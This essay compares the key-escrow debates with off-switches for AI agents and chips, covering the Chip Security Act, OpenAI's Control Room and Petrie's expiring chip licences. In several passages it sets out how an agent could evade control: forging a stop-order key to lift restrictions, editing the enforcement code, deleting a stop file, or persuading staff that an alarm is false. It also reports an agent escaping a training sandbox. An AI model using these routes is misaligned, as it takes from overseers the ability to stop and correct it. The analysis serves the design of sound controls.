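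Charles Wright, a computer scientist at Portland State University, and Varia proposed in 2018 to make access cost a lot of money. They called their design "crypto crumple zones", after the parts of a car that deform in a crash to protect the passengers. Software builds a mathematical puzzle into the key for each message, so that anybody with enough computing power can recover the message without anyone's help. Because nobody holds an escrowed key, none can be stolen, and the scheme is also suitable for messages in transit.

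An eavesdropper would first have to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle costing hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and then pay between $1,000 and $1 million for each message. Even at the lowest price, reading a million messages would cost a billion dollars on top of the cost of the puzzle. Wright and Varia modelled part of the puzzle on the calculations that Bitcoin miners perform, because market prices provide a good estimate of what those cost. Varia said in Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018) that the gatekeeper puzzle might change every year or two. It would have to be hard enough that only governments could solve it, even a few years later.

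A high price keeps out most criminals, but it doesn't establish who has a warrant. A foreign intelligence service with a billion dollars could get in as easily as the FBI, possibly without anyone else knowing. Once it had paid the entry fee, it would consider $1,000 a bargain for a message about a secret weapon or a planned merger. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer granted that such schemes might be elegant in theory, but thought police were unlikely to accept prohibitive costs in legitimate investigations. Lowering the price enough for ordinary police forces to afford it would also make mass surveillance easier.

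### Leaving a public record

In most escrow systems, someone who steals a decryption key can use it without leaving a trace. A thief who uses a signing key, however, produces something that investigators may find, such as a fraudulent certificate or signed malware. Two proposals from 2021 tried to make every use of an access system leave public evidence too.

Kleppmann, in *Harm Reduction for Cryptographic Backdoors*, suggested that a messaging company keep a public log of the warrants it accepts. Each entry gives the country or state that issued the warrant, the type of crime, and the start and end dates. It also contains a cryptographic commitment to the identity of one device. The commitment hides the identity from the public and prevents the company from later swapping it for another.

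To begin an interception, the company publishes the entry and sends the device a message that reveals the identity in the commitment and proves that the entry is in the log. The messaging app checks that the identity is its own and, if it is, silently uploads unencrypted copies of the user's messages to a police server until the warrant expires. Many apps can already back up messages similarly, so they would need little new code. There is no master key, and police cannot recover messages that the user has already deleted.

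Since each entry covers one device, a government that tapped a million phones would add a million entries to the log. But Kleppmann would also let companies add fake entries to hide the exact number and timing of warrants, so the log would show only the maximum number of warrants. If a company published 1,000 entries every month, genuine warrants could rise from 50 to 900 and outsiders would see no difference. They would have to rely on an oversight board, which would see every warrant and its target and could stop abuse. Kleppmann accepts that such a board might become too docile, and hopes that public pressure over the published numbers would keep it strict, though that is harder if many entries are fake.

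The app must also carry out the check as designed, and a company under secret pressure could ship a version that skipped it. Criminals could move to an app without the access feature, though Kleppmann doubts that many would, because they could not be sure that the FBI was not secretly running the alternative, as it had done with an app called Anom.

Green and two co-authors wanted the encryption itself to enforce publication, so that people would not have to trust software or officials to do it. In their system, police must first get a warrant from a judge. Before they can decrypt any messages, they must also publish some information about the warrant on a public ledger, along with a proof that it complies with limits agreed in advance, such as a maximum number of targets. The ledger contains no secret keys, so someone who broke into it would find nothing there that could decrypt a message.

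For messages sent after the warrant takes effect, the sender's software encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. What the police can recover from their copy depends on a test, θ, which compares the warrant with details such as the sender and recipient:

- If θ(message details, warrant) = 1, police recover the message.
- If θ(message details, warrant) = 0, police learn nothing about it.

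Suppose the warrant covers messages to one suspect. If a friend writes to the suspect, θ is 1 and police can read the message. When the same friend writes to a neighbour, θ is 0 and police cannot read their copy. The software calculates θ from an encrypted form of the warrant, so the friend need not learn who the suspect is.

Police often want older messages as well, and these are much harder to provide. When the friend sent a message last year, nobody knew whether a warrant would ever cover it. The encryption must keep the message secret from everyone but the recipient until police publish a suitable warrant, and then let police read it, without anyone having stored a key to all past messages. Green and colleagues use extractable witness encryption, which here lets police open a message by proving that the warrant is on the public ledger. They also proved that any system of their type that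 opens past messages must contain this kind of encryption in some form, so the difficulty is probably hard to avoid.

They describe their system as resistant to abuse, but do not claim that it prevents all abuse. A corrupt judge and corrupt police could still approve an improper warrant, but they would have to leave public evidence of it. The operators could then replace the system's keys, though this would not protect a dissident whose messages the police had already read.

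### How far the research has got

In August 2018, Savage, Varia and two other researchers presented proposals at a workshop of the Crypto conference. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *CRYPTO 2018*, reported that the security community still generally believed no safe middle ground existed. The discussion was lively but produced few technical criticisms of particular designs. Pfefferkorn feared that governments would cite the proposals' existence as evidence that experts were divided. According to Monteiro, the US attorney general used Ozzie's proposal this way in a speech soon after it became public.

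Monteiro's 2026 survey concludes that researchers with different opinions of exceptional access agree that no proposal is ready for the phones of billions of people. Savage says the same, and Green and colleagues attach a similar warning to their own system. Lear (2025) observes in *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore* that researchers have proposed a number of access mechanisms that nobody has used. These mechanisms therefore have no operating record to be judged by. But Monteiro also quotes the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum's point that nobody has shown that every useful form of access would create an unacceptable risk. Critics have found serious faults in particular designs, but these faults don't prove that all designs must fail.

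Monteiro also thinks both sides have focused too narrowly on security. A law could require a design like Savage's in every phone and ban police from buying hacking tools. Those tools depend on flaws that manufacturers have not repaired, so if police stopped paying for the tools, fewer people might have reason to keep the flaws secret. Phones might then become more secure overall, even with the new access mechanism. But the government would have required every phone, including those of people suspected of nothing, to be built to open for the police. Monteiro argues that this matters for privacy even if nobody ever breaks the mechanism, and that comparing security risks cannot account for it.

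### The protections these designs share

The proposals differ a good deal in their mathematics, but they rely on a fairly small set of protections:

| Protection | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence: someone must have the device in hand | Remote attacks on many devices at once | Does not stop a thief who has the device, and is little use for intercepting messages |
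| Delay: access takes a long time | Quick, secret access while the owner is not looking | Also slows urgent investigations |
| One target at a time: each authorisation opens one device | Mass surveillance, or one theft that exposes everybody | Fails if a master key exists behind the separate authorisations |
| Visible use: the owner or the public can see that access took place | Secret surveillance and undetected theft of keys | Often reveals abuse only after it has happened |
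| Cost: each use consumes money, labour or public goodwill | Routine use against large numbers of people | Rich attackers can pay, and poorer police forces may not be able to |

Most of these protections work by giving up something the US government demanded in the 1990s. Requiring physical presence largely rules out intercepting messages, a long delay makes the two-hour deadline impossible to meet, and a dead phone or a notice on the screen reveals the access to the target. Kleppmann's design keeps more of what police want, including secrecy from the target, so it has to rely more heavily on the oversight board and the messaging company.

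The protections also depend on one another. Clear needs a separate PIN for each phone, but somebody who stole the manufacturer's private key could open any phone in their possession. Needing the phone itself would limit how many they could open, and the disabled phones might eventually reveal that the key had been stolen. If the thief could also bypass the chip that disables the phones, the owners might never find out.

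## Is a key that stops an AI system like a key that reads messages?

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most advanced AI systems run on, answered yes in August 2025. Some policymakers had proposed building in switches that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia called such a switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

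Nvidia's main objection was that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. A well-designed system has several layers of protection, so an attacker who defeats one cannot shut everything down, but anyone who captured the switch could. Nvidia's chips run in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so a shutdown could be dangerous. The company accepted the features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. It wrote that a kill switch would be more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

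Nvidia's history of Clipper is partly wrong. Nvidia wrote that researchers had found fundamental flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". Clipper was a chip, and the flaw that Blaze found helped the chip's users rather than outsiders. Nvidia also wrote that Clipper created centralised vulnerabilities, which is plausible, but too few people bought the phones to test this. Nvidia was right that the government's access put customers off.

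It left out the fact that matters most for AI chips, which is that Clipper's users could defeat its access mechanism because they physically had the device. A smuggler with a crate of GPUs is in the same position. Clipper is therefore some evidence that a chip's owner may be able to defeat a control built into the chip, and much weaker evidence that outsiders will seize that control.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

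The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, supports the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to catch the smuggling of AI chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Action Fund replied to Nvidia that the company was attacking something the bill "explicitly forbids". The Action Fund wanted companies to verify where their exported chips are and, like Nvidia, did not want kill switches.

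Its preferred method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer a thousandth of a second after sending a question, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its answer with a key that never leaves it. Otherwise, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles.

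The Action Fund gave three reasons why this would not be a second Clipper. The check needs only a software update, and it cannot read anyone's data. Companies would also run it openly and tell the government only after confirming that a chip had gone astray, whereas Clipper was a classified programme with a secret cipher. The first two reasons are good, but the third overstates Clipper's secrecy. The government promoted the chip publicly, and the main thing it kept secret was the cipher.

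It also understates what the government might get. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the bill offered in June as an amendment to the House defence bill, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the bill covers. That record would be useful to foreign spies, as Google's list of surveillance targets presumably was to Chinese agents.

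Huizenga's version doesn't ban kill switches either. It says the law may not be interpreted as directing the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention backdoors. Lawyers might also argue over whether the secretary could require a kill switch later. After a study due within two years, the secretary could require "enhanced" mechanisms, and the study must cover whatever methods the secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. That sounds much like an off-switch, though the clause on kill switches would be a strong argument against requiring one.

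The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July senators planned to put it and two other chip bills into their version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final package. Faisal (2026) wrote the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that congressional leaders might release the package within days. The Act is therefore close to becoming law, but its final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

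Some supporters of the Chip Security Act think it has become too weak. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version gives the government a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. Rehman added that better ones might take about four years. Companies could also comply through "periodic" inspections if the Commerce Department agreed. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out beforehand.

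Nvidia has accepted some tracking. On 30 November it told newer cloud companies outside the United States that they must run its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses operating data and signal delays to check whether they are where they should be. Nvidia and the Action Fund now both accept that software can check a chip's location, and both regard a kill switch as a vulnerability. Neither explained in any detail why a key that stops a machine should be as dangerous as a key that reads messages.

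### What a thief could do with each kind of key

An escrow key decrypts secrets, while a stop key signs commands. Julian Sanchez examined this difference in a 2018 Cato Institute commentary on Clear, Ozzie's design for opening locked phones. Like other critics, he said staff would use an access key far more often than the keys that sign software updates, but he thought the more important difference was what happens after a key is stolen.

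If a thief uses a stolen signing key to send out a malicious update, the company revokes the key once a device owner or researcher finds the update, and the thief's copy becomes useless. A thief with a decryption key can keep opening copied files without anyone noticing.

Sanchez put this in economic terms. Security is adequate if breaking it costs an attacker more than the attacker expects to gain, and a key that works many times undetected is worth much more effort to steal. Suppose each use of a stolen key has a probability p of revealing the theft, after which the owner revokes the key. The thief then gets 1/p uses on average, which is two if half of all uses reveal the theft and a thousand if one in a thousand does. If each use is worth $10,000, the key is worth $20,000 to a thief in the first case and $10 million in the second. The key needs far stronger protection in the second case,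 even if it looks like the same kind of key.

The wholesaler's AI agent orders stock and pays suppliers. If a competitor steals the duty engineer's key and signs a stop command, the agent stops ordering. The engineer notices, finds a signed command that nobody at the company gave, and replaces the key. Sanchez's argument works well here because the competitor can use the stolen key only about once.

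A single use can still do a lot of damage. The saboteurs who halted Polish trains didn't need to stay hidden, and someone with a key that could stop every GPU in a country might need to use it only once. A halt can also be hard to notice. If an attacker stops the wholesaler's fraud monitor, the lack of alarms looks the same as a day without fraud. The company would have to make the monitor report regularly that it is running, and treat a missing report as a warning.

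A forged order that lifts a restriction is more dangerous. Suppose the agent itself gets hold of the manager's key and signs an order letting it pay any supplier for an hour. Work carries on as usual, but among the ordinary payments is one to an account that nobody has approved. The accounts department may find it at the end of the month, or never. If the forged order instead lets the agent read the payroll, there is no strange payment to find. The manager's signing key has then given the agent secret access to data, which is what people feared from escrow keys. How visible the misuse is depends on what the signed command does.

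The wholesaler still has an advantage over the owner of stolen files. A forged override does nothing until the wholesaler's own server accepts it, and the server can record the order and alert the manager before carrying it out. Sanchez doubted that designers could reliably force someone with a stolen decryption key to leave such a record, because the thief could usually fake confirmation of a log entry. Faking it would be harder on the victim's own server, but the wholesaler's agent also runs there.

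### When the system is inside the machine

The cryptographers who opposed escrow worried mainly that outsiders or corrupt employees might steal the stored keys. An AI agent is more like Clipper's users, because it is close to the mechanism meant to control it. If the agent can read the code that enforces a stop order, it can look for mistakes there. If it can change the code, it does not need the key, since it can make the server skip the signature check. The wholesaler may even have asked the agent to maintain that code. In tests, AI systems have sometimes got past measures meant to oversee them.

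An agent also acts faster than its supervisors. Two hundred copies that each take one action a second would take 720,000 actions during a one-hour override. The US government wanted escrow agents to answer within two hours, but a stop order may have to work within seconds. Somebody must therefore keep its key within reach, where it is easier to steal. The risk of theft is tolerable if the key can only stop the agent, but it would be reckless to take that risk with a key that can also lift restrictions. The company does not have to use one key for both.

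An agent running many copies of itself could divide among them the search for a number that passes a weak check, such as Clipper's checksum. Dividing the search would not help them forge a typical modern signature, which takes around 2^128 steps, because a million copies (about 2^20) would still face 2^108 steps each. They would do better to look for an error in the software, or to send plausible requests to every manager until one agrees.

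An agent is also harder to stop when it runs as many copies. If there are 200, an order that stops one leaves the other 199 working. A single order that stops them all is much more useful, but the key that signs it resembles the master key that Savage tried to avoid in his design for phones.

However, the wholesaler owns the system and wants the control to work, an advantage that no government had with Clipper. It can tell its staff whenever it uses the stop order, test the order each week and repair it when a test fails. The 1997 group accepted that businesses might want spare keys to their own files for similar reasons. The wholesaler can also already stop the agent by cutting the power to its servers. A stop order gives it a quicker and tidier way to do something it was already entitled to do, whereas escrow gave the government a new power over other people's messages.

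Critics of key escrow could recommend not building it at all. A company whose AI agent spends the company's money can hardly do without a mechanism for stopping the agent, so it has to treat the critics' objections as warnings about how to design that mechanism.

### Which objections to escrow apply to AI

The table applies the main objections to a company that runs its own AI system and holds its own keys.

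| Objection to escrow | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief can use a stolen key secretly | Weaker | A forged stop order interrupts work, and a forged override has to pass through the owner's server. An override that lets the system read data may still go unnoticed. |
| A stolen key opens years of old messages | Weaker | A command key gives no power over the past, and the owner can replace it. Keys that decrypt old checkpoints are an exception. |
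| The need for quick access prevents careful storage | Unchanged | Stop orders should be much rarer than police requests, but they may have to work within seconds. |
| One theft can harm everybody | Unchanged | A key that stops every copy of a widely used system would be a very attractive target. |
| Thousands of agencies and complicated procedures lead to mistakes | Weaker | A few colleagues can run the process. |
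| Secrecy prevents the owner from catching improper requests | Weaker | The owner gives the orders and can see every use. |
| Impostors can deceive the people who hold the keys | Stronger | The system may write the reports on which keyholders rely, and can approach many of them at once. |
| The party under control can bypass the mechanism | Stronger | The system runs on the same computers and may be able to change the code that enforces orders. |
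| Criminals will switch to a product without the access path | Weaker | The company chooses what it runs, though this will not help if a copy of the system gets onto other computers. |
| Other governments will demand the same access | Weaker | No government needs to hold the key to a company's own agent. |

If the agent can bypass the code that enforces an order, it doesn't matter that the company stored the key carefully or that only a few colleagues could use it. Counting the rows therefore can't show that stop keys are mostly safe. Critics of key escrow focused mostly on protecting keys. For an AI system, the code that checks the keys needs at least as much attention.

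### Chips in other countries

Most of the "weaker" entries assume that the owner holds the key. Suppose the United States required an off-switch in exported GPUs, and a data centre in Malaysia bought ten thousand of them. The Commerce Department would hold the key, or Nvidia would hold it under the department's orders. The data centre would have a reason to defeat the switch and physical access to the chips, as Clipper's users had to their phones.

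The Malaysian company would take little comfort in knowing that misuse would be visible. It might worry less about a thief than about the rightful keyholder, who could switch off its chips during a trade dispute. The company would notice the shutdown immediately but could not revoke the key.

Malaysia's government might then ask for its own key or ban the chips. Sanchez asked whether "other, nastier regimes" would demand whatever access to phones the United States got, and an off-switch could prompt the same demand. China objects to much milder measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction in July to the plan to add the Chip Security Act and the other two bills to the defence bill.

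The Action Fund argues that location checks would help American exports. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If the United States cannot tell where chips go, it must either tolerate smuggling or restrict sales to countries where smuggling is likely, which encourages those countries to invest in Chinese technology. Location checks would let it sell to more of those countries. This argument for location checks is reasonable, but an off-switch could have the opposite effect, because a buyer who fears a remote shutdown has a reason to buy Chinese chips. Even location checks might cause some resentment, because Huizenga's version exempts chips in the United States and foreign data centres would have to accept a control that American ones would not.

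## Where can a stop order be enforced so that the system cannot touch it?

A signed stop order has no effect until hardware or software acts on it. The component that carries out a stop order or refuses an action, whatever the AI system does, is called the enforcement point. If the wholesaler's agent can alter the enforcement point, the company gains little from keeping the engineer's key safe.

Computer security had a good description of such a component long before AI agents existed. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's answer was a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It had to meet three conditions:

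- The computer always invokes it, so no request can go round it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Size matters because a large mechanism may contain a way round that nobody has noticed.

Suppose the wholesaler's programmers put the check inside the agent's own program. Before each action, the program looks for a file called "stop" and quits if it finds one. This check is small, but the agent can edit the program or delete the file. It might do so without trying to escape, for example while tidying up files it doesn't recognise. A bug elsewhere in the program could also keep the check from running.

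### Refusing a job its next output

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system of the same name that tracks and stops the company's research jobs. A job might train or test a model, run agents or process data. The system covers every research job that involves inference (running a model to produce output).

Most agents consist of a model and an ordinary program that calls it. The program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model generates text that names the next action. The program carries out the action, sends back the result and requests another. Separate software, called the inference engine, runs the model. An agent that takes a hundred steps has to call the engine about a hundred times, and OpenAI put its check there.

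凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains the sequence:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they detect a problem, they raise an alarm or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine checks whether that ID still has permission to run.
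4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the engine refuses the request and the model generates nothing more.

The job's own code plays no part in the refusal, so it doesn't need to receive the stop order or cooperate with it. This matters because research agents often write and run code in their own workspace, and they could change a check kept there. A large laboratory also runs many kinds of jobs written by many people, and if each job needed its own check, somebody would eventually forget to include it or get it wrong. Engineers only have to build the check into the engine once.

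A job may keep running for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay comes from a cache, where the engine stores Control Room's recent answers so that it doesn't have to check every request. If the engine stored a "yes" just before the stop order arrived, it can keep serving the job until that answer expires. OpenAI is shortening the delay and wants to eventually stop jobs instantly. That would probably require the engine to check far more often, or Control Room to send each order to every engine at once.

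Two hundred agents that each take one action a second could take 7,000 actions in 35 seconds, still far fewer than the 1.8 million they could take in two and a half hours. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an agent ran for that long in September after it reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. However, a faster switch does not speed up the decision to stop a job. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has made that decision, while the two and a half hours presumably include the time it took to notice the problem and decide what to do.

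OpenAI has tried to speed up the decision as well. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. When people have to judge an alarm, OpenAI requires staff to pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

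The most useful part of that rule is that the activity stops by default if staff are busy or cannot agree, so a model gains nothing by merely confusing them. It could still gain by persuading them that the alarm was false, so they have good reason to rely on records that the model did not write. If the activity continues while they investigate, two hundred agents could take 360,000 actions in half an hour. The rule therefore suits puzzling alarms better than urgent ones, which the monitors need to be able to act on by themselves.

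### How Control Room measures up

Control Room comes fairly close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the computer always invoke the check. A research agent cannot get another decision from its model without going through the engine. But the agent may already have started a process that needs no more decisions. If the wholesaler's agent had written a simple script that reorders stock every night, cutting off the model would leave the script running. The company would also have to stop the agent's programs and withdraw its access to accounts.

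The engine also can't refuse requests that never reach it. If somebody copied the model to other computers, the copy would run on an engine without this check. OpenAI's public services are outside Control Room too. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says these services have a more centralised design and that it can already take their models offline.

The job IDs also need protection. If a job could set its own ID, it might continue under a new one after Control Room had terminated the old one. The surrounding infrastructure therefore has to assign the IDs and attach them to requests, without relying on the job's code.

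Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request Control Room covers until the service returns. An AI system that disabled it would therefore halt its own work, whereas cutting the wire to an ordinary stop button may leave the machine running. This protection covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced ("frontier") models, and the company is extending it to other research.

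Failing closed works well when an answer is missing, but a wrong answer is harder to deal with. If an intruder altered Control Room so that it approved a terminated job, the engine would receive a normal-looking "yes". It could refuse only if it could detect the alteration, for example by checking each answer for a signature made with a key that the intruder lacked. The engine needs protection too, because an AI system with permission to edit the engine's code might be able to remove the check. The company would then depend on whoever reviewed the edit.

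Control Room does less well on size. Looking up an ID in a list is about as simple as a security check can be, but the inference engine around it is a large program that engineers keep changing to make it faster. To trust the check, reviewers would have to examine the cache, the connection to Control Room and every other route to the model.

OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached that standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) may continue. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

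The monitoring models could never meet Anderson's standard because nobody can test a large AI model completely, so it makes sense to keep them separate from the switch. A separate monitor may still miss a problem or stop a harmless job, but its mistakes don't damage the mechanism that carries out the next order.

### Licences that run out

OpenAI can rely on its inference engine because it controls the computers. If the computers were in somebody else's building, the owner could replace the engine. James Petrie, who works on hardware for AI governance, has designed off-switches for the chips themselves.

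A government cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip. It may not know where the chip is, and the owner can disconnect it from the internet and shield it from radio. Petrie's designs therefore use a dead-man's switch, a control that stops a system unless fresh permission keeps arriving. Some trains have a pedal that works this way, braking the train if the driver collapses and stops pressing it. If the owner of a smuggled chip blocks every message from the government, the chip gets no permission to run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licences as a pause button that governments or international bodies could use to halt AI development on chips that companies had already installed.

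An early version, described in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, put the switch in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates a device. A regulator issues licences, which are small signed files. Each licence identifies a chip, has its own number, and allows a certain amount of use, measured in ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10^15 ticks, which would last 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, on a chip that makes two billion ticks a second.

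When the chip starts up, the firmware looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if all of these are true:

- The licence is for this chip.
- Its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is reasonable, for example not negative.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

The firmware records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware checks for another licence. If it finds none, the chip stays halted.

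This requires some security features that many chips already have. The chip must verify that its firmware comes from the manufacturer, and it must prevent a return to older firmware that lacks the licensing check. It also needs memory that keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to alter. Otherwise the owner could restore a copy of the memory made before the chip recorded a licence as used, and use the same licence again.

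Nvidia's public description of the H100, a widely used AI chip, suggests that it has all these features, though Petrie could not tell how much protected memory was free. If only tens or hundreds of bits were available to record used licences, a regulator would have to issue fewer, larger licences. If the chip had no suitable memory, it could instead create a request containing random data each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it.

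Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first working version in about three months and, in the best case, deploy it within a year, even to chips already sold. Special hardware would take two to four years. The faster approach offers weaker protection against tampering. Someone with physical access to the chip might disable the meter or the mechanism that halts the chip, and a single flawed firmware release could give owners a lasting way to bypass the check. Petrie aimed for less than perfect security. An attack that needs expensive equipment and delicate work on every chip is much less serious than one that a smuggler can repeat cheaply on thousands.

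An owner might also stockpile licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. To counter this, the regulator could send each chip new licences only after receiving signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

### Ten thousand checks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed replacing the single check with thousands. Each "security block" is a small circuit with its own random number generator, signature checker and counter. It works as follows:

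1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner passes this to the authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero, it halts the part of the chip it controls.

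Each block controls a small operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If even a few of these operations fail, the chip's results will be wrong. Petrie points out that a defender normally has to protect every weak point because an attacker needs to find only one. Here an attacker would have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

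The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that the signature checker, the largest part, needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, or roughly 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip

Space is therefore a minor obstacle. It would be harder to fit thousands of blocks into the layout of an advanced chip and persuade a manufacturer to do it. New chips also take years to design, and replacing those already in use would take longer.

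An owner could reuse an old licence only if a block happened to generate the same nonce again. Suppose a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years. That would make about 36 trillion old licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce would match one from any of those licences is about 1 in 10^25.

The main design also stores no secret on the chip, because a block needs only the public key to check a licence. A smuggler would therefore gain nothing by taking the chip apart to read its circuits. A Clipper chip, by contrast, had to contain its permanent unit key.

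Public-key signatures make this possible, but a dead-man's switch can work without them. Petrie also outlines blocks that do store secrets, in case somebody breaks the signature scheme, perhaps with a quantum computer. One of these uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 random bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them that the licence must contain. A hundred licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had seen every licence would then know about half the bits in the next one and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

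That is much weaker than a signature, but a chip could contain both kinds of block. A mathematical discovery that broke the signatures would not affect the shared bits. Petrie suggests using several signature schemes for the same reason.

Anderson would probably have approved of the blocks' size, because engineers can thoroughly examine a circuit of 40,000 transistors. Most of the 10,000 blocks could be copies of one design, although engineers would have to examine each additional design too. They would also need to check the layout of all 80 billion transistors to confirm that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks. A factory might not build what the designers drew, so Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits.

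The design has not been proven to protect against a determined state. Petrie analysed it on paper, without building a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed better protection against physical tampering among the problems researchers still had to solve for controls of this kind.

### If the threat is the AI system

Petrie designed the blocks to stop people who possess the chips. The main opponent is a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The more ambitious goal is to withstand a country that tries to unlock them openly. An AI system running on the chips would be in a very different position from these opponents.

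The blocks should be considerably harder for an AI system to tamper with than for the smugglers Petrie had in mind, unless the system gets people or machines to do physical work for it. Software cannot cut into a circuit with an ion beam, as a well-equipped laboratory might, or replace a public key that is part of the chip's wiring. This advantage is smaller for the firmware version, because its weaknesses include software flaws as well as physical ones.

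A licence applies to a chip and not to the program running on it. If the wholesaler's agent starts misbehaving on a licensed chip, the chip will keep working. The authoriser can refuse the next licence, but this will stop every other program on the chip too. Petrie suggests that later versions might permit only particular models or approved kinds of work. The blocks would then have to recognise what the chip was running, which is much more complicated than counting operations, so they would be harder to verify.

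Renewal also becomes a weak point. Data centre operators would want to automate it, because requesting millions of licences by hand would be impractical. If the authoriser's computer automatically signs requests from any customer in good standing, an AI system that has taken over a customer's servers can obtain licences without forging anything. To cut it off, the authoriser would need a warning from a source the AI system did not control.

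The switch is also slow. If each chip has a day's allowance left when the authoriser stops signing, two hundred agents could take about 17 million more actions. A day's delay hardly matters for making stolen chips worthless, but it could matter a great deal when an agent is doing damage.

Even the nonces could cause problems for data centres that their owners deliberately keep disconnected from outside networks. Petrie estimates that the requests would send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and notes that this may worry those owners. If the aim is to contain an AI system in such a data centre, the software it runs on should not be able to choose or alter the data sent with the requests.

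Control Room and chip licences have largely opposite strengths, so a company could use both. Control Room can stop a single job within 35 seconds, but it depends on software that a capable AI system might eventually reach. Software cannot rewrite the security blocks that enforce chip licences, but these blocks stop whole chips, perhaps a day late. If an agent blocked a stop order, the authoriser could withhold new licences, and the agent would lose its licensed chips when their allowances ran out. This assumes that the authoriser hears about the problem and that the agent has no other chips to move to. For years the agent probably would have other chips, because older ones would have no security blocks.

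### What failing closed costs

When a safeguard that fails closed breaks down, every job that depends on it stops. If a service like Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, those jobs would still be stopped for almost nine hours a year. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that. Nvidia's warning about hospital scanners and air-traffic radar is more persuasive here, because stopping some machines is itself dangerous. Those machines might need to switch to a simpler control system instead of shutting down.

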